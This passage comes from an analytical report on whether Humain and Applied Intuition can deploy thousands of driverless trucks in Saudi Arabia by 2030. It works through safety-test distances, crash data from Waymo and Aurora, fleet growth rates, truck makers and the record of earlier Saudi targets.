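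For a benchmark of one fatal crash per 100 million kilometres, the required distance is 300 million kilometres. A thousand trucks that each drove 200,000 kilometres a year would cover it in 1.5 years, while a hundred would take 15 years. The partners therefore need to deploy a large fleet before they can prove that the trucks are safe enough for one.

One fatal crash would not mean the trucks had failed, but it would lengthen the test:

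| Fatal crashes during the test | Distance needed | Time for 1,000 trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million km | 1.5 years |
| 1 | 474 million km | 2.4 years |
| 2 | 630 million km | 3.1 years |
| 3 | 775 million km | 3.9 years |

Whether the trucks could drive 300 million kilometres without a fatal crash depends heavily on luck. Trucks twice as safe as the benchmark would have only a 22% chance of doing so, and even trucks ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time. Other drivers would cause some of those crashes, so the benchmark has to include such crashes too for the comparison to be fair.

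The benchmark of one fatal crash per 100 million kilometres is roughly the US rate for large trucks. The right Saudi figure would be the rate of fatal crashes involving heavy trucks per kilometre they drive on the same kinds of highway. National road deaths are no substitute, because they include deaths on city streets and in crashes without trucks. If the Saudi rate were three times the American one, 100 million kilometres would be enough, which 1,000 trucks could drive in six months, but passing the test would show only that the trucks met that higher crash rate.

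The calculation also assumes that the trucks stay the same. A new software version could be safer or more dangerous than the one used during the recorded driving, and a record from clear days does not prove safety in dust. If an update is small, companies can reasonably count some earlier driving, but they need to explain why it still applies.

A fleet can test its safety sooner by counting less serious crashes, which happen more often. If crashes that injure someone were 30 times as common as fatal ones, a fleet could test its injury rate over 10 million kilometres, which 50 trucks would cover in a year. That is realistic for a first Saudi route. The result would not establish the rate of fatal crashes, because a truck could avoid many minor crashes and still make a rare, fatal mistake at full speed.

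### Crash rates of driverless vehicles

The best published crash rates come from Waymo's robotaxis. A study led by Kristofer Kusano compared 56.7 million miles (91 million kilometres) of driving without a safety driver, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. The robotaxis had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The researchers worked for Waymo, but outsiders can check the crash reports they used, which American companies must file with the federal safety regulator.

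This is strong evidence that a driverless vehicle can be safer than human drivers, but it doesn't apply directly to the Saudi trucks. The study covered cars on city streets, not heavy trucks on motorways, and the cars used Waymo's software. Waymo's fleet has since grown enough to cover 300 million kilometres in less than 11 months.

Driverless trucks have a much shorter record. Aurora had driven 250,000 miles (402,000 kilometres) without a driver by February 2026, according to Al Majalla. Even if there were no fatal crashes over that distance, the rule of three would only rule out a fatal crash rate above one per 134,000 kilometres, about 750 times the benchmark. The trucks may be very safe, but that distance is far too short to prove it.

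## Can the fleet grow to thousands by 2030?

The largest self-driving truck fleets in the United States have only dozens of vehicles each. Aurora's is the best comparison for the Saudi plan, because its trucks haul ordinary freight on long public highways and the company has published targets that outsiders can check. Aurora had 25 trucks in July 2026 and wanted about 200 by the end of the year. Humain and Applied Intuition would need at least ten times that target by the end of 2030.

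### Aurora's first 18 months

Aurora planned to launch in April 2025 with a single truck and add more in stages, according to Quartr's *Aurora Innovation (AUR) Q3 2024 earnings summary*. It had previously aimed for the end of 2024. Al Majalla reported that regular service between Dallas and Houston began in May 2025.

A couple of weeks later, Paccar, which owns the truck brands Peterbilt and Kenworth, asked Aurora to put a person back in the cab. Paccar was worried about prototype parts in the trucks, according to Trucking Dive. Aurora called this person an observer rather than a safety driver because the software remained responsible for all the driving.

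Aurora counts miles driven with an observer in the cab as driverless. Its total passed 100,000 miles in autumn 2025 and 250,000 by February 2026, and reached nearly 440,000 (708,000 kilometres) before a new type of truck entered service in July, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*. One truck could hardly have driven more than 8,000 miles in the two weeks before the observers returned, so someone was in the cab for almost the whole distance. These miles are still useful safety evidence if the observers never had to step in. Aurora said its software had caused no collisions, according to AllMind's *AUR Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026). But an observer costs about as much as a driver, so the miles don't show that a haulier can save money.

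Aurora worked around Paccar's objection by buying trucks from another manufacturer, International. Troy (2025) reported that Aurora had five trucks in regular service when it announced the purchase in autumn 2025, and wanted ten by the end of the year. The engineering company Roush now fits the International trucks with backup systems and Aurora's sensors at a dedicated plant, according to Aurora (2026). The trucks entered service on 22 July 2026 with no need for anyone in the cab, three weeks after the end of the second quarter, Aurora's original deadline.

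A week later, Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, told analysts that 25 trucks were operating, but only "a handful" were the new ones, Transport Topics reported. He expected 20 to 25 of the new trucks by the end of September and "a couple of hundred" trucks in total by the end of the year. In its results that day, Aurora (2026) promised "hundreds of driverless trucks on the road this year".

Aurora would need to add an average of 13 or 14 trucks a week to go from about 25 at the end of September to 200 three months later. Roush expected to deliver 20 a week, but only by the end of the year, according to Transport Topics. If Roush's output rose steadily from two a week to 20, it would deliver about 140 trucks in those three months, and Aurora would finish the year with around 170.

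Aurora's revenue gives a rough idea of how many trucks were working in the third quarter. The company expects 200 trucks to bring in about $80 million a year, or $400,000 each, according to CFi.CN. Revenue for the quarter was $3.0 million (Wilder, 2026, *Analysts’ Recent Ratings Changes for Aurora Innovation (AUR)*), about what 30 trucks would earn at that rate. Aurora had forecast $8 million for the fourth quarter, equal to an average of 80 trucks. Both figures fit a fleet that was growing roughly to plan, with nearly all of its growth still to come.

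### Gatik and the Chinese fleets

Gatik runs smaller trucks on short, repeated trips between warehouses and shops, for customers such as Walmart, PepsiCo and Kroger. It first ran trucks without a safety driver in Arkansas in 2021. The United States has only a few dozen self-driving trucks, so Gatik's fleet still can't be large. Its trucks would suit local trips between Saudi highway yards and warehouses better than long drives between cities.

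China has many more self-driving trucks, but most of the heavy ones on public roads carry a driver. Pony.ai, which also runs robotaxis, reported more than 190 trucks in 2024 and has been developing convoys in which a person drives the first truck and several others follow with empty cabs. Inceptio has sold well over a thousand heavy trucks with driver assistance for highways, but that technology is far below Level 4.

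Convoys could be a useful halfway step for Saudi Arabia. A convoy of five would spread one driver's pay over five loads, cutting the driver cost for each from 11 cents a kilometre to about 2. The lead driver could also deal with police and breakdowns. But all five trucks have to be ready to leave together, and the convoy has to stop when its driver needs to rest.

Chinese companies such as Neolix and Zelos also have thousands of small driverless delivery vans on city streets. These vans show that a fleet can reach the thousands quickly once the vehicle is cheap and a crash is unlikely to kill anyone. But they are slow and light, so they provide little evidence about driving a loaded truck at 80 km/h.

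### The growth rate

Suppose Humain and Applied Intuition have 20 driverless trucks at the end of 2027. That would be a good start, since Aurora had five about six months after its launch, all with observers. If a fleet grows from *N*₀ to *N* trucks in *T* years, its average yearly growth factor *g* is:

*g* = (*N*/*N*₀)^(1/*T*)

Growing from 20 trucks to 2,000 is a hundredfold increase. The fleet would have to grow about 4.6-fold each year to get there in three years, or tenfold each year to get there in two.

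| Target | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 | End of 2030 | Growth per year | New trucks a week in the last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 by the end of 2030 | 20 | 93 | 431 | 2,000 | 4.6 times | 30 |
| 5,000 by the end of 2030 | 20 | 126 | 794 | 5,000 | 6.3 times | 81 |
| 2,000 by the start of 2030 | 20 | 200 | 2,000 | – | 10 times | 35 |
| 5,000 by the start of 2030 | 20 | 316 | 5,000 | – | 15.8 times | 90 |

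Starting a year late raises the required growth rate as much as moving the deadline up a year. If the first 20 trucks arrive at the end of 2028 instead of 2027, the fleet has to grow tenfold a year to reach 2,000 by the end of 2030.

Waymo's robotaxi fleet doubled from about 1,500 cars in May 2025 to 3,000 in February 2026, equivalent to growing 2.5-fold in a year. At that rate, a fleet of 20 trucks at the end of 2027 would grow to about 310 by the end of 2030 and would not reach 2,000 until the end of 2032. Waymo was growing from a much larger base, which makes a high rate harder to sustain, but it had already carried paying passengers without a driver for years.

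Small truck fleets have grown faster. Aurora went from five trucks to 25 in about nine months, although the later figure may include trucks still under supervision. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that Kodiak had ten driverless trucks in the Permian Basin in late 2025, and that fleet had grown to 37 by the end of September 2026. Both fleets grew at close to or above 4.6 times a year, but that took only 20 more trucks at Aurora and 27 at Kodiak. On the slowest path in the table, the Saudi fleet has to add almost 1,600 trucks in 2030 alone.

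Aurora expects its growth to slow. It forecasts 2027 revenue 150% above its late-2026 level, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026). If the late-2026 level is the $80 million a year expected from 200 trucks, 2027 revenue would be $200 million, which is what 500 trucks would bring in over a full year at the same rate. The number of trucks could be higher, because customers who own their trucks will pay Aurora less per mile.

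### How late the partners could start

Fleet growth can be less steady than a growth rate suggests. A developer may have a few dozen trucks for years and then add hundreds as soon as one design is ready. Roush's plant is meant to reach 1,000 trucks a year. A plant of that size would take about two years and three months to convert 2,000 trucks if it spent the first six months working up to full speed.

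The Saudi partners would therefore have to start large-scale conversion by about October 2028 to have 2,000 trucks by the end of 2030. If the deadline is the start of 2030, they would have to start in October 2027, within weeks of the latest date for the first trucks if the "within a year" headline is right. One plant would need more than five years to convert 5,000 trucks, so the partners would need several plants or a truck maker's own assembly line.

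October 2028 is conceivable, since it is about half a year after Isuzu's deadline for a Level 4 truck in Japan. But the design would have to be finished by then, including the trailer connections, cooling and backup brakes. A fault found in 2029 would mean recalling hundreds of trucks as well as fixing the production line.

The safety evidence would also lag behind the fleet's growth. If the fleet followed the path from 20 trucks to 2,000 and each truck drove 200,000 kilometres a year, it would have covered about 54 million kilometres by the end of 2029 and 260 million by the end of 2030, still short of the 300 million needed for the fatal-crash test.

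A regulator could still allow the expansion based on other evidence. But if a serious crash in 2029 or 2030 stopped new trucks from entering service for six months in 2030, the fleet would miss the target by many hundreds of trucks.

### Who could build the trucks

The trucks are the hardest part of the plan to speed up. For more than a year, an objection from the truck maker Paccar kept Aurora from running its trucks with empty cabs, even though the software was already doing all the driving. No truck maker has publicly agreed to let Applied Intuition's software drive its trucks in Saudi Arabia without a person inside.

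Several manufacturers could in principle have a suitable truck by 2028:

| Truck maker | Closest available design | Main problem for Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Isuzu | Level 4 truck for Japan, due by March 2028 | A rigid truck for roads where traffic drives on the left |
| Traton | International tractor with backup systems fitted by Roush | Roush's plant works only for Aurora |
| Volvo | VNL Autonomous, built on a factory line in Virginia | Already tied to Aurora and Waabi, which make rival software |
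| Daimler Truck | Freightliner Cascadia with duplicate brakes and steering | Has its own software company, Torc |
| Paccar | Test version of a self-driving platform | Does not yet want to remove the driver |

Volvo is the furthest along with factory-built trucks. It already installs Aurora's system in the VNL Autonomous at its plant, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. FleetOwner reported in October that Volvo and its partners had launched a service in Texas. Volvo doesn't plan to begin driverless work until the first quarter of 2027, so the trucks presumably still have people on board.

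Paccar is more cautious. Its chief executive, Preston Feight, said in July that the company did not yet plan to remove drivers from its self-driving trucks, according to Transport Topics. Paccar intends to fit Aurora's third-generation equipment to trucks on its own assembly lines, but the parts maker Aumovio won't start making it until the second half of 2027.

Isuzu and Traton look like the most natural choices because both already work with Applied Intuition. Isuzu has assembled trucks in Dammam since 2012, which would help with parts and repairs, but it would have to adapt its work in Japan to a tractor for long semi-trailers. Traton owns International, and one International tractor already runs with backup systems, though Roush added them. Traton also sells Scania and MAN trucks, which are common in the Gulf. A Chinese manufacturer might be cheaper and quicker, but security concerns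 could deter Applied Intuition, an American company that also works for the US Navy.

Conversion is probably the fastest way to start. Aurora took less than nine months from announcing its purchase of the International trucks to running the first ones without an observer. If Humain chose a tractor in early 2027, converted test trucks might be ready by the end of that year. But Aurora's software had already driven on public roads for months without anyone at the controls, which Applied Intuition has not reported doing with any highway truck.

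### Sensors, routes and yards

The supply of ordinary sensors should not limit the fleet's growth. If each truck needed six lidars, 2,000 trucks would need 12,000 and 5,000 would need 30,000. The Chinese manufacturer Hesai alone shipped about half a million in 2024. Supply would be tighter if Applied Intuition needed a special long-range lidar or chose not to buy Chinese ones. Backup steering and brakes for heavy trucks are a bigger worry, because far fewer companies make them and each system has to fit a particular vehicle.

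New routes have become easier to add. Aurora opened its second route, from Fort Worth to El Paso, six months after its first, and said no rival had reached a second American market as quickly, according to AllMind's *AUR Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). At first the trucks could travel without a driver only westbound, and Aurora was still validating the return trip. By July 2026 it had ten driverless routes, according to AutoTechInsight's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks for 10 US Sun Belt routes*. Over the same period it extended driverless operation to night, rain, fog and strong wind.

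Fort Worth to El Paso is about 600 miles (966 kilometres), almost the same distance as Jeddah to Riyadh. The Saudi fleet could do most of its work on three or four such routes, so the first is likely to take much longer to open than all the others together. The remaining difficulty is dust, which is not on Aurora's list of new conditions.

Adding yards and staff takes money and planning but no new technology. The 2,000 trucks in the earlier example need about 800 support staff. Most would join in 2030, and each would need training before the trucks arrived, so the operator would be paying hundreds of people before the trucks earned any income. It would also have to sign up customers in advance. Aurora managed this in the United States, where customers had booked all its capacity through the third quarter of 2026, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to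 Phoenix* (2026). Saudi hauliers have less reason to book early because their drivers cost much less.

### Why Saudi Arabia could go faster

A single state-backed buyer could order a thousand trucks at once, whereas Aurora has to persuade hauliers one by one. Aurora's largest prospective order, 500 trucks for Hirschbach, is spread over two years. A large order would give a truck maker a reason to design a Saudi version and a parts supplier a reason to reserve capacity. Humain could also seek freight from other state-controlled firms. Maaden's wartime expansion of its truck fleet showed that such a firm can act quickly when it has to.

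The rules are national too. An American operator has to deal with each state it drives through, while one set of Saudi authorities regulates the whole trip from Jeddah to Riyadh. If they approved the system on one highway, they could extend the permit to similar highways without starting again.

Applied Intuition also benefits from starting later than Aurora, which began in 2017. Sensors now cost less, and simulation and AI models are much better. Aurora said in February 2026 that its software had become general enough to expand across the southern United States. If a newer end-to-end system can learn a road from less data, Applied Intuition might do in two years what took Aurora five. AI can also speed up programming and the search for rare failures, but heat tests will still take a summer, and a truck will still need as long to drive a million kilometres.

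These advantages would make it easier to grow from 200 trucks to 2,000 in Saudi Arabia than in Texas, but they do less to bring forward the first trip with nobody in the cab.

### Missed dates elsewhere

Developers of self-driving trucks have a poor record of predicting when their trucks will run without drivers. The Canadian company Waabi said in June 2024 that it would launch fully driverless trucks in 2025, but it did not. TuSimple, an American developer, drove a truck on an Arizona highway with nobody on board in December 2021, but gave up its American business two years later. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) describes the industry of the early 2020s as "a graveyard of failed startups and R&D projects", but reports "signs of life" now.

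Some of the delays had causes other than bad software. Waabi was relying on a new truck from Volvo, and Aurora had to put people back in its cabs because of its truck maker's concerns. Embark, whose technology Applied Intuition bought, ran out of money first. The Saudi plan has a wealthier backer than Embark had, but like Waabi and Aurora, it depends on a truck maker.

Aurora launched within weeks of its last two target dates, after missing earlier ones by much more. This suggests developers can predict the final steps fairly well once they have a working system and a truck. As of late 2026, Humain and Applied Intuition have not publicly shown either for Saudi highways, so their 2030 target is more like the early forecasts than the recent ones.

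### How other Saudi targets have turned out

Humain is young and its main data centre targets are still years away, so it doesn't have much of a record. It announced its 18,000-processor supercomputer in May 2025, and more than a year later the project was still under way. Humain has since raised its 2030 data centre target, which shows ambition and more money but not that it is building faster.

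Saudi Arabia has done well with targets that depend mainly on software and regulation. Electronic payments reached 70% of retail transactions in 2023, two years ahead of the government's schedule. The Riyadh robotaxi pilot finished in about three months instead of twelve.

Large physical projects have gone worse. The Riyadh Metro opened in December 2024, more than five years late. Ceer, the car company that PIF set up with the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn, planned to sell its first electric cars in 2025 but had sold none by the end of that year. Planners of The Line, a linear city in the desert, expected 1.5 million residents by 2030 but had reportedly cut that forecast to fewer than 300,000 by 2024.

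The sample is small and uneven, but Ceer is probably the closest match. It also had a PIF owner, a foreign technology partner and a vehicle that nobody had built before. The trucking plan should be easier in one way, because the partners can convert an existing truck instead of building a car factory. Software approval may go as smoothly as it did for the robotaxi pilot, but the trucks and yards may arrive late.

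### The world's largest network

Applied Intuition says the Saudi network would be the world's largest but does not say by what measure. Al Majalla supports a narrower claim, that thousands of driverless trucks on public roads would be the largest such operation anywhere. This is clearly true when compared with the fleets of 2026.

The claim is weaker if the trucks keep their safety drivers, which the published target allows. Inceptio's customers already have over a thousand trucks that steer themselves on highways with a driver on board. Mines around the world have more than 2,000 driverless haul trucks, although no single public network connects them. The answer would also differ if networks were measured by length of road, since a few hundred trucks spread across all Saudi trunk roads could cover more ground than 2,000 between Riyadh and Jeddah.

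The Saudi fleet would also have to be larger than its rivals' fleets in 2030. If Aurora has 200 trucks at the end of 2026 and Roush then builds 1,000 a year, Aurora will have 4,200 by the end of 2030, not counting any that Volvo or Paccar build. Aurora may well fall short of that, but if it doesn't, Humain could deploy 2,000 driverless trucks on time and still have less than half as many as Aurora.
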